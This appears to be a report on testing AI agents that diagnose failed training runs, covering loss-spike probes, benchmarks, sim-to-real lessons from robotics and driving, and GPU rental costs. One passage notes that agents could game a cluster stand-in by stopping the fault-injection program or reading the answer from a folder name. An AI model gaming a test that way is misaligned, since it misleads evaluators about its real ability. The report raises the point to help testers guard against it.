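In an invented task, two runs train the same small model, and in both the loss jumps from 3 to 6 and recovers after 50 steps. In run A, a configuration error gives the embedding layer far too high a learning rate for 20 steps, but the log includes only the learning rate of the other layers. In run B, a third of the tokens in 20 batches are random. If a random token has a loss of about 12, the average loss is ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 3 = 6. The tester adjusts the error in run A until the two loss curves match.

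The agent has the code, the data, and checkpoints from before and during the spike:

| Probe | Run A: learning rate | Run B: corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss on the spike's batches with an earlier, healthy checkpoint | About 3 | About 6 |
| Measure the loss on clean text with the parameters from the first high-loss step | High | About 3 |
| Compare gradients and updates layer by layer | The embedding layer's updates are too large for its gradients | Gradients change before any update looks unusual |
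| Repeat with the correct learning rate and the same data | No spike | Spike |
| Repeat with clean data and the same settings | Spike | No spike |

The agent should first rerun the step with nothing changed, because a spike that moves or disappears may come from faulty hardware. The first two probes take little compute because they need no training. The last two confirm the cause. If either change removes the spike, as it might in a case like PaLM's, the agent should report a combination of causes. It should continue each repeat for several hundred steps, because Chen and colleagues found that skipping high-loss batches only postponed the next spike.

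Looking at the tokens with the highest loss can lead the agent to blame the data when the model has become unstable. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, hiding 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, which seems to point to bad data. But at the peak of another spike, a harmless phrase about a war commemoration had a loss of 610 because the model had become unstable. Replacing one word with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7.

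### Benchmarks with unhealthy training runs

*ML-Dev-Bench* (2025) includes seven debugging tasks, with problems such as exploding gradients and shape errors. Of the five agent setups it tested, two solved four tasks each, one solved two, and two solved one each. These scores cover few tasks and date from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

Newer benchmarks are stricter. SilentTrain Bench, introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), gives an agent a complete code repository with a training bug that raises no error. The agent must reproduce the bug, fix it and run a check, and a hidden test then evaluates the repair. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) uses runs whose loss and gradients look healthy, so only an evaluation on held-out data reveals that the model isn't learning. *AI Training Manager* (2026) gives an agent the same instructions for training failures that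 can need opposite remedies, so a fixed habit such as always lowering the learning rate should fail.

A training run can recover even if the agent's diagnosis was wrong. *AutoRL* (2026) lists 11 failures in a 352.5-hour training campaign run by agents, including several NaN errors. After one NaN error, the agent added a safeguard on a ratio. Another appeared 11 hours later, and the agent then changed the learning rate and numerical precision. A benchmark should therefore keep the repaired run going well past the point of the original failure before scoring the agent.

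### Spikes that small runs may miss

Molybog and colleagues saw no explosive divergence in their models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, moderate instability at 65 billion, and prominent spikes at 546 billion. They warn that a spike reproduced at small scale may have a different cause from one in a large run and need a different fix. Factors other than size also matter, since the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* needed 43 rollbacks, compared with 13 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

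The timing of spikes is just as hard to reproduce. In *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In six *K2-Horizon* runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67% of spikes came that early, and the developers suspect that the constant rate caused the later ones. A short test, or one in which the learning rate falls steadily, could miss these late spikes.

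Chen and colleagues made late-training failures appear sooner by training tiny models on about 570 tokens per parameter, well below the roughly 3,200 used for the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model. But their learning rate of 0.1 was more than 300 times *K2-Horizon*'s peak rate, and they acknowledge that their findings may not transfer to natural spikes in larger models.

Recordings could fill part of this gap, because the *K2-Horizon* developers have published the training logs for every model size. The logs contain spikes from a very large model after months' worth of steps. Nobody has established the cause of most of these spikes, so, as with the failed Acme job, a tester could not score a diagnosis of them. Nobody has tested whether an agent that explains planted spikes in small models can also explain the spikes in these logs.

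## What robotics and self-driving tests show about trusting a simulator

It is unknown whether an agent that does well on any of the stand-ins described so far would also do well on a real cluster. Roboticists face a similar problem because tests on real robots are slow and need constant supervision. For years they have run the same control programs in a simulator and on hardware and compared the scores.

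*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well its results predict real-world results, rather than by its fidelity. An emulator as accurate as PrismLLM could still rank two diagnostic agents in the wrong order, and a much cruder one could rank them correctly.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models, which steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room. They scanned a laboratory with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used earlier in a public competition. Each model made 45 runs in simulation and 45 on the robot. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

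Almost all the models reached nearly every goal in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.18. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they show no linear relationship.)

Much of the disagreement between the simulator and the real robot came from collisions. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real one stopped, and some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. On a score that combines success with the directness of the route, one model trained with sliding got 0.80 in simulation and 0.58 on the robot. Another, trained without sliding, got 0.64 and 0.59. When the researchers switched sliding off in the simulator, the two models' simulated scores were 0.44 and 0.58.

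Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs of models from nine to five, out of 36. Real robots do move imprecisely, so the most predictive setting was unrealistic in leaving out this error. The researchers suspect that their simulated error didn't match the actual robot's. They also chose the setting using the same nine models on which they measured the improvement, so the correlation would probably be lower for new models.

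### Correlations from robot arms

Most of the later studies use robot arms. In this field, a policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robots. For one of these robots, the paper compared six policies on tasks such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, and reported an average correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real results. An easier method, which measures a policy's error on recorded demonstrations, reached only 0.308. Three of the six policies were the same program at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning. The six policies therefore had an unusually wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

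The SIMPLER scenes approximate real ones by placing simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background and using rough values for mass and friction. Making one part more realistic could worsen the simulator's ranking of policies. Li and colleagues measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, which they introduced. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. The measure is the average of these differences across all policies.

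Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials. If the simulator reverses the order of the last two, the largest differences for the three policies are 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, and the average is 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it reverses the first two, the differences are 20, 20 and 0, and the average is 0.133. A rank correlation would be the same for both mistakes.

In a drawer-opening test, the violation was 0.087 with the photographic background alone. Matching the drawer's surface to the real one raised it to 0.142, and matching the robot's arm as well lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of a scene confuses the policies. But the test had only three policies, so two of them swapping places in the ranking could account for such a difference.

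In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from short videos of real rooms. They compared four policies in six scenes, with 20 real trials per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Nearly all of these policies had scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a popular simulated benchmark. Those scores were too close together to predict how the policies would rank in reality, where their performance ranged from poor to good.

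SIMPLER did less well in a newer comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five recent policies in three simulators and on a real robot, using nine tasks and 1,115 real trials. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. The robot, tasks and policies all differed from those in the 2024 study, so both SIMPLER figures may be right. Predictive validity depends on the combination of simulator, policies and tasks, so it can be lost when any of them changes.

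The correlation can also vary within one simulator. VLA-Arena's was 0.987 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but 0.241 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes to the layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes had the largest effect. The study recommends choosing simulators in which policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. For clusters, the equivalent check is whether agents find the same kinds of fault difficult on simulated and real clusters.

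Some simulators use a neural network to generate video of what would happen next. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies, using 100 GPU-hours. But Jain and colleagues found that a different video model often showed false outcomes when a robot touched an object, and its ranking of policies was clearly wrong.

| Study | Number of policies | Correlation with real results |
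|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 | 0.18 for success, or 0.844 after tuning |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 0.924 |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 0.9 on average |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 0.785, 0.725 and 0.402 for three simulators |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.989 |

### A high correlation with the wrong ranking

Researchers sometimes get more data points by treating each combination of policy and task as a separate point. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 such pairs, and *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports 0.9686 over 22 combinations of robot and task. Such a figure can be high just because some tasks are harder than others. In this invented example, a simulator ranks two agents wrongly on both tasks:

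| | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, easy task | 90% | 80% |
| Agent B, easy task | 80% | 90% |
| Agent A, hard task | 20% | 10% |
| Agent B, hard task | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over the four points is 0.96. A tester who pooled killed processes with silent data corruption could get an equally high correlation, because most agents will find killed processes much easier. *H2RBench* also reports rank violations within each task to guard against this.

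Conversely, a simulator can rank policies well and still be far off on their success rates. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% of real trials and 73.75% of simulated ones. The real difference between the policies is small enough to be chance, so the wrong order alone would not be alarming. But the second policy's simulated success rate was more than twice its real one.

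### Randomized simulators

Domain randomization constantly varies a simulator to keep a program from relying on the simulator's errors. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world would be just one more variation to the network. The network located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

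Randomization still requires a good simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually first calibrate the simulator to the real system, so that the random variations cover the conditions the robot will meet.

Randomizing scenes also works better for training policies than for evaluating them. When Li and colleagues averaged each policy's results over many randomized versions of a scene, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.778, compared with 0.924 when they matched the scene to the real one. Some of the policies were sensitive to unrealistic colours, which were more common in the randomized scenes.

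Randomized tests make it harder to memorize answers. *X2Real* (2026) varies the objects, layouts and instructions and keeps training scenes separate from test scenes, warning that a policy can exploit a fixed simulation by learning particular scenes. Its best policy succeeded in 53.9% of trials under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones.

For cluster tests, randomizing server names, fault locations and start times should make shortcuts such as always blaming rank 1 useless. But randomization can't supply evidence that the simulator always leaves out, so an agent that never sees a GPU's error counters there won't learn to read them, however often the tester changes which rank is faulty.

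### Cars in recorded traffic

Researchers have compared recorded and interactive tests of self-driving software. Testers of diagnostic agents have the same choice between a fixed record and a live system. In an open-loop test, the program receives a recorded drive and predicts what the human driver did next, but its predictions don't move the car. In a closed-loop test, the program controls the car, so the car's next position depends on the program's last decision.

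Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two programs with the same prediction error can drive very differently. Suppose that every tenth of a second, one program moves a car 2 cm off course, alternating between left and right, while another always moves it 2 cm to the right. Their errors are the same size, but after ten seconds the second car is two metres off course. Testing on a recording doesn't reveal this drift because every new frame comes from where the human driver was.

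Codevilla and colleagues improved the correlation by using side-facing cameras and by adding up errors over time, weighted by speed. They ran their driving tests in the CARLA simulator, so the study shows that recordings are a poor guide to simulated driving. The result could be different on actual roads.

nuPlan, a later benchmark, uses recorded road data for both kinds of test. *NuPlan* (2021) describes two versions of the closed-loop test. In one, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If it brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may run into it, and the program could lose points for a sensible decision. In the other version, a planning model controls the surrounding cars so that they can react.

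*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports a negative correlation between nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop scores. A set of driving rules more than twenty years old did better in the closed-loop test than all the leading learned planners. A developer who chose a planner by its open-loop score would therefore tend to pick a worse one.

The closed-loop test may have its own bias. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a rule-based planner called IDM got the highest closed-loop scores, but similar rules also controlled the other cars. The researchers acknowledge that this may have given IDM an unfair advantage. A cluster test could have the same flaw if one team wrote both the simulator's fault messages and the agent's runbook.

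In 2025, researchers were still studying how the two kinds of test relate. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examines this for programs that predict other cars' movements. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes another score for recorded drives, because it was still unclear how well the usual scores reflected driving on the road.

If a simulator disagrees with a recording, only road data can show which is right, and companies that operate cars can collect that data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) mentions other recent work that combines simulated tests with logged data from real drives. The paper's own method, developed for robot arms, is similar and would also suit clusters.

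### From robots to clusters

A diagnostic agent has an advantage over a robot because it works with text, numbers and code. A stand-in that runs the real PyTorch program produces many of the same messages as a cluster because it uses the same software. Kadian and colleagues had to write a software bridge before their navigation models could switch between Habitat and the robot with a one-line change, but an agent that reads logs and runs shell commands doesn't need one.

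Jain and colleagues traced most of their simulator's error to small visual differences, such as missing shadows. The closest equivalent on a cluster is inconsistent telemetry, such as a normal temperature reading from a GPU that is slow because the tester lowered its clock. If the drawer experiment carries over to clusters, improving one source of evidence while leaving the others crude could make a test less predictive.

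Agents can also exploit a cluster stand-in, much as the navigation models exploited the walls. They can stop the program that injects the fault or read the answer in a folder name. The danger is probably greatest for agents that train on the stand-in. Jain and colleagues found that a little training in simulation improved the correlation between simulated and real results, but too much reduced it. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, agreement was best with 10 demonstrations per task, while 20 made the pattern of failures less realistic than none did. A tester should therefore record how much each agent has practiced on the stand-in.

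The comparison with robots fails when the real system is much larger than the one available for testing. A laboratory can buy the robot arm it simulates and test it every day, but a 32-GPU job may have to represent a job on 16,384 GPUs. Some failures, such as Lablup's storage bottleneck, come from interactions that don't occur in the small job, so calibrating a simulator on a few servers would not have revealed that the bottleneck was missing from it.

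Rare failures are also hard to repeat. A roboticist can put a can back on the table and try again, but if a failure needs a particular network load and a marginal GPU at the same time, an operator may wait weeks for it to recur. Two agents may never face it under the same conditions.

Finally, a camera can usually show whether a robot picked up a can, but the cause of a real cluster failure may remain uncertain even after the job is running again. The real results used to check a simulator can therefore contain errors too.

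### A paired study for diagnostic agents

None of the cluster studies described so far ran the same agents on matched faults in a stand-in and on a large cluster.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends checking any simulated evaluation against paired real outcomes and defining what counts as one unit. For diagnosis, that unit could be the agent, whose overall scores should agree, or the incident, where the agent should succeed or fail in both settings. A study could measure both in the following way:

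1. Choose at least 20 agents that differ in their language models, tools and ability. Fix their versions, instructions and time limits before the first test.
2. Choose 40 faults, for example five each of eight types. Plant each one in a 32-GPU job and in a job on a large cluster, with a different rank and start time so that an agent can't reuse an answer.
3. Add ten healthy jobs in each setting. Start every agent without any memory of earlier runs, and test half of the agents on the large cluster first.
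4. Grade every answer against the same key, which gives the faulty component and the cause.
5. Calculate each agent's share of correct answers in both settings, then the correlation and the mean maximum rank violation across agents.
6. Repeat the calculation for each fault type, and count how often the two settings agree on individual incidents.

If the tester adjusts the simulator to improve the correlation between simulated and real results, the tester should measure the final correlation on a separate group of agents. Kadian and colleagues did not do this for their tuned result.

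The number of agents matters because each agent contributes only one point to the correlation. A standard approximation converts the correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), where *n* is the number of agents. Converting the two ends back gives a 95% confidence interval. For an observed correlation of 0.8, the intervals are:

| Agents | 95% confidence interval |
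|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

With five agents, a correlation of 0.8 could come from a stand-in whose scores are unrelated to the agents' real performance. By the same formula, a single correlation of 0.9 among four policies, as in Jain and colleagues' study, has a confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. Their result is more convincing because they found high correlations in all six scenes, but every scene used the same four policies.

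The formula assumes that the agents are independent. Twenty prompts for one language model would provide much less information than 20 different models. Testing each agent on more faults makes its score more precise, but it can't replace testing more agents. An agent that gets 28 of 40 faults right scores 70%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This noise tends to lower the measured correlation and makes the ranking of two similar agents unreliable.

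The small number of real tests usually limits how precisely a simulator can be checked. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are much less certain because there were fewer real trials. Extra simulated trials still help. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), increasing them to 200 per policy narrowed the confidence intervals. Automation can also make real tests less laborious. *AutoEval* (2025) automates trials on real robots, and its results agreed with human-run tests better than those from the SIMPLER simulator did.

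An operator who needs one agent's success rate rather than a ranking can use Badithela and colleagues' method. It corrects a large number of simulated tests with a few paired ones:

estimated real score = average stand-in score + average of (real score − stand-in score) over the pairs

Suppose an agent diagnoses 70% of 400 incidents on a stand-in. The tester picks 40 of them at random and reproduces them on the cluster. The agent solves 75% of these 40 on the stand-in but only 60% on the cluster. The estimated success rate on the cluster for all 400 is therefore 70 + (60 − 75) = 55%. In robot experiments by Badithela and colleagues, this method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%. There is no reduction if success on the stand-in barely predicts success on the matching real incident, and they include an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate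 to help.

Both designs use planted faults on the real cluster, so they test the effect of size but not whether planted faults resemble natural ones. To test the resemblance, an operator could give the agents read-only access to new incidents as they occur and record the agents' answers before engineers find the cause. Once a repair has confirmed the cause, the tester could plant the same fault in the stand-in and run the same agents there. These paired results would accumulate slowly and exclude any incident whose cause nobody confirmed.

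## What the tests cost

The paired study just described would put 20 agents through 50 incidents each on a large cluster. On 1,024 rented GPUs, those 1,000 episodes would cost about $12 million, whereas an attempt on a recorded incident can cost less than a dollar. One formula covers both:

cost = repeats × (GPUs × price per GPU-hour × hours + model usage) + fixed costs

An episode is one agent's attempt to diagnose one incident. Its hours include setup, the time until the job fails, diagnosis and confirmation. Model usage is what the tester pays for the agent's language model. The fixed costs are building the stand-in, labelling each incident with its true cause, and updating the stand-in as training software and hardware change.

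### Rental prices in late 2026

Rental prices are a reasonable guide even for an operator that owns its cluster, because a GPU that runs a test can't do other work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out GPUs in Capacity Blocks, which customers reserve for fixed dates and pay for in advance. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an H100 in the United States at $5.19 an hour. AWS raised its prices by about 15% in October, according to *Amazon-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new price as $5.97. The calculations below use $6 an hour.

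EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the H100's transaction price at $2.74 an hour and its median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November market prices for the newer B200 and B300 chips.

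| GPU | Market and on-demand prices, October–November | AWS Capacity Block |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 to $4.50 | $5.97 (October) |
| B200 | $8.50 to $9.52 | $12.36 (August, before the increase) |
| B300 | $9.50 to $10.85 | $14.04 (August, before the increase) |

The cheaper offers may not include the fast network between machines that a large training job needs and that AWS includes in its blocks. Prices at Lambda, another cloud company, give a rough idea of how much the network can add. Lambda charged $5.54 per H100 in a networked cluster of 256 in late 2025, and listed an H100 in a single eight-GPU machine at $2.99 in early 2026. The cluster price was 85% higher, but it also covered managed software, and the two prices date from different months. Sacra's *NeoClouds Win on Reserved GPU Pricing* gives about $6.16 for an H100 with fast networking at CoreWeave, close to the $6 used here.

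A cost estimate also needs a date. Rental prices rose 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A worked example from AWS uses the March 2025 price of $31.46 an hour for a machine with eight H100s. By October 2026 the same machine cost $47.76 an hour, so a test would have cost about 50% more.

### The smallest booking

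For a short test, the minimum rental period can matter more than the hourly price. Capacity Blocks run from one day to several weeks, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. At $6 per GPU-hour, renting 1,024 GPUs for a day costs $147,456, even if the test takes only two hours. In 2025, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed a two-week minimum for clusters, which would cost about $2.1 million for the same number of GPUs at the same rate.

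AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* limits each block to 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, so the tester would need two blocks for 1,024 GPUs. AWS places the machines within a block close together, but doesn't promise this for separate blocks. A job that spans both could have network delays that a purpose-built cluster would not have. Customers can reserve at most 256 machines in total, or 2,048 GPUs, so they can't rent 8,192 GPUs this way. They also can't cancel a block.

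Even a smaller cluster may be unavailable. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive says that AWS has committed most of its large-scale capacity through 2027. Stevens (2026) reports in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* that buyers also face pressure to commit to GPUs for several years. A company that already has a large cluster can run a two-hour test much more easily than an outside researcher can.

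### Two hours on a real cluster

Suppose a test on 1,024 GPUs takes 20 minutes to set up, and the job fails 10 minutes later. The agent spends an hour on the diagnosis, and the confirmation rerun takes another 30 minutes. The test uses 2,048 GPU-hours and costs $12,288, plus model usage.

Half of that pays for GPUs that do nothing useful while the agent reads logs and the language model generates text. Each minute of diagnosis costs $102. In FaulT-Bench, the benchmark of small emulated networks, Tseng and colleagues paid between 12 and 45 cents for model usage in an average completed run, depending on the agent. A run took about six minutes, which would cost $614 with 1,024 GPUs waiting. A fast agent is therefore worth paying for on a real cluster, since a model that cost $50 more per episode but finished ten minutes sooner would save almost $1,000 overall.

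A hang also costs $1,024 before the watchdog reports it, at PyTorch's default time limit of ten minutes. The tester can set a shorter limit, as long as healthy collectives still have time to finish.

The tester can also save the evidence after a crash and use the GPUs for something else while the agent works. This is harder with a hang, because the agent may need to inspect the stuck processes. Freeing GPUs in a prepaid block saves money only if there is other work to run on them, such as the next incident. AWS starts shutting machines down half an hour before a block ends, so a one-day booking has about 23.5 usable hours, enough for 11 two-hour episodes at $13,405 each. If the agent diagnoses the failures off the cluster, each episode needs the cluster for only an hour, so 23 fit at $6,411 each.

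In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, the 9% of runs that ended without a diagnosis accounted for 23% of the spending on models. These runs made more than twice as many tool calls as completed ones. On a large cluster, an agent that keeps searching would also leave the GPUs idle, so the test needs a firm time limit.

### The same price for three stand-ins

At $6 per GPU-hour, the stand-ins cost far less than the real cluster. The last column shows the smallest one-day booking that would be large enough.

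| Test | GPU-hours | GPU cost | One-day booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cluster of 1,024 GPUs, one episode | 2,048 | $12,288 | $147,456 |
| NVIDIA's fault pool, all 34 experiments | At most 252 | At most $1,512 | $4,608 |
| PrismLLM, one emulation of 8,192 GPUs | About 341 | About $2,048 | $36,864 |
| Replay of a recorded incident | 0 | $0 | None |

NVIDIA's pool limits each job to half an hour, so an experiment costs at most about $44. The diagnosis starts after the job has ended, so no GPUs sit idle while the model runs.

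NVIDIA designed the pool for GB200 machines, which cost more than H100s. At AWS's August price of $10.58 per GPU-hour, the pool would cost $2,667. Repairs to the diagnostic program add to this, and five full rounds would cost five times as much. By default, the loop runs two jobs at once and needs up to 64 GPUs. With one job at a time, 32 GPUs are enough and the experiments take at most 17 hours, which fits into the one-day booking in the table.

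A two-hour episode on 8,192 real GPUs would cost $98,304, 48 times the $2,048 cost of PrismLLM's emulation on 256. Later episodes could cost even less than the emulation because the tester can reuse the job's recording. In a startup test, Xi and colleagues prepared an emulation with 8,192 ranks on two servers in 44 seconds. If those servers' 16 GPUs were enough for the agent's investigation, an hour would cost $96. Twenty such investigations from one recording would average $198 each, including the original $2,048. A fault that changes the order of operations would require a new recording.

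Replaying recorded telemetry needs no GPUs, but someone has to establish what caused each incident. If three engineers each spend two hours checking the evidence at $100 an hour, labeling one incident's cause costs $600. The same money would pay for 1,500 agent attempts at 40 cents of model usage each.

### FaulT-Bench's bill

FaulT-Bench has the best-documented costs of any such evaluation. A full pass took 59 hours and cost $165 in model usage. Keeping 1,024 GPUs idle for that time would have added about $362,000.

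Tseng and colleagues ran everything three times because the score changed by at least half the scale between passes in 8% of scenario-agent combinations. They also tested the agents on rewritten complaints, which brought the total to 3,960 runs and $1,525.

The rewritten complaints were more expensive to investigate. Three full passes at $165 each cost $495, which leaves about $1,030 for the other 2,160 runs, or 48 cents per run instead of 28. When the complaint named no device or address, Claude Code read four times as much text per completed run as it did with an accurate description of a real fault. A tester who estimates the budget from clear incidents will probably set it too low.

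The $1,525 also leaves out the work of the people who wrote the test. The benchmark has 560 complaints, including the rewritten ones, and three people independently checked each one. If each check took 15 minutes, the checking alone would have taken 420 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $42,000, about 28 times the model bill. GF-Bench's model bill is also low, about $11 for GPT-5.4 to read the raw logs of all 110 test runs, but someone first had to produce those logs on real GPUs.

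### Recording once and replaying often

By recording a large failure, a tester can spread its cost over many attempts. Suppose the tester plants a fault on 1,024 GPUs, saves the evidence and confirms the cause with a rerun. Without the hour of diagnosis, this costs $6,144. If 20 agents each try the recorded incident three times, the recording costs $102 per attempt, compared with $12,288 for an attempt on the real cluster.

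Detailed recording also takes GPU time. Xi and colleagues found that PyTorch's profiler lengthened the steps of a 128-GPU job by up to 20%. The tester can't add missing measurements later without repeating the run, so it may be worth accepting the slowdown once. A naturally occurring incident uses no extra GPU time, but the tester then has to get it labeled.

The saving depends on how long the stand-in remains useful. Suppose one costs $100,000 to build. That is $100 per episode over 1,000 episodes, but $2,000 per episode if a software update makes the stand-in obsolete after 50. Simulators are especially vulnerable to software updates. Xi and colleagues claim that SimAI doubles developers' work and that Phantora's developers have to model each CUDA operation by hand. These are claims about competitors, but training software does change often enough to make keeping a simulator up to date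 a real expense. Published recordings also lose value once models have trained on them.

### How many real episodes are enough?

If a cheap stand-in for real episodes ranks agents wrongly, the operator may deploy a worse agent and lose more money in idle GPUs than the test saved. An agent that adds one hour to an outage on 16,384 GPUs wastes $98,304, enough to pay for eight real episodes on 1,024 GPUs.

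Eight episodes don't provide much precision. The table assumes that the agent diagnoses 75% of incidents correctly and gives the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate:

| Real episodes | GPU cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $98,304 | 41% to 93% |
| 20 | $245,760 | 53% to 89% |
| 40 | $491,520 | 60% to 86% |
| 100 | $1,228,800 | 66% to 82% |

With a budget of $100,000, a tester can therefore detect a serious problem with a stand-in, but not a moderate one. If an agent scores 75% on the stand-in but solves only two of eight similar incidents on the real cluster, the tester should stop relying on the stand-in's score, because an agent with a true rate of 75% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If it solves five, the tester has learned very little. Choosing between two agents of similar ability would take many more episodes.

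The price of a stand-in should include the cost of regularly checking it against real episodes. If a team replays 3,000 incidents every three months at 40 cents each and also runs eight real episodes as a check, the replays cost $1,200 and the check costs $98,304. The total comes to about $33 per replay, which is still cheap, but almost all of it is the cost of the check.

Badithela and colleagues' correction method could save 8 to 10 of 40 real episodes, or about $98,000 to $123,000, if it worked as well as it did with robots. But if the stand-in is a two-hour job on 32 GPUs, at $384 per episode, 400 episodes would cost $153,600. The method would then cost more than it saved, unless the team needed those tests anyway. If the stand-in were one of NVIDIA's short experiments, at about $44 each, 400 would cost roughly $18,000, and the method could be worthwhile.

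The full paired study would cost $12.3 million for 1,000 episodes on 1,024 GPUs, plus $384,000 for the matching 32-GPU jobs. Testing each agent on ten faults instead of 50 incidents would reduce the large-cluster cost to about $2.5 million. But the standard error of a 70% score would then be 14 percentage points, too large to distinguish agents of similar ability.

Operators of large clusters can test agents more cheaply on failures that happen anyway. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. Agents with read-only access could diagnose such failures without delaying the restart. Labeling 100 incidents at $600 each would cost $60,000, slightly less than five planted episodes on 1,024 GPUs, and would give the precision in the last row of the table. These tests would not show whether an agent can safely intervene.
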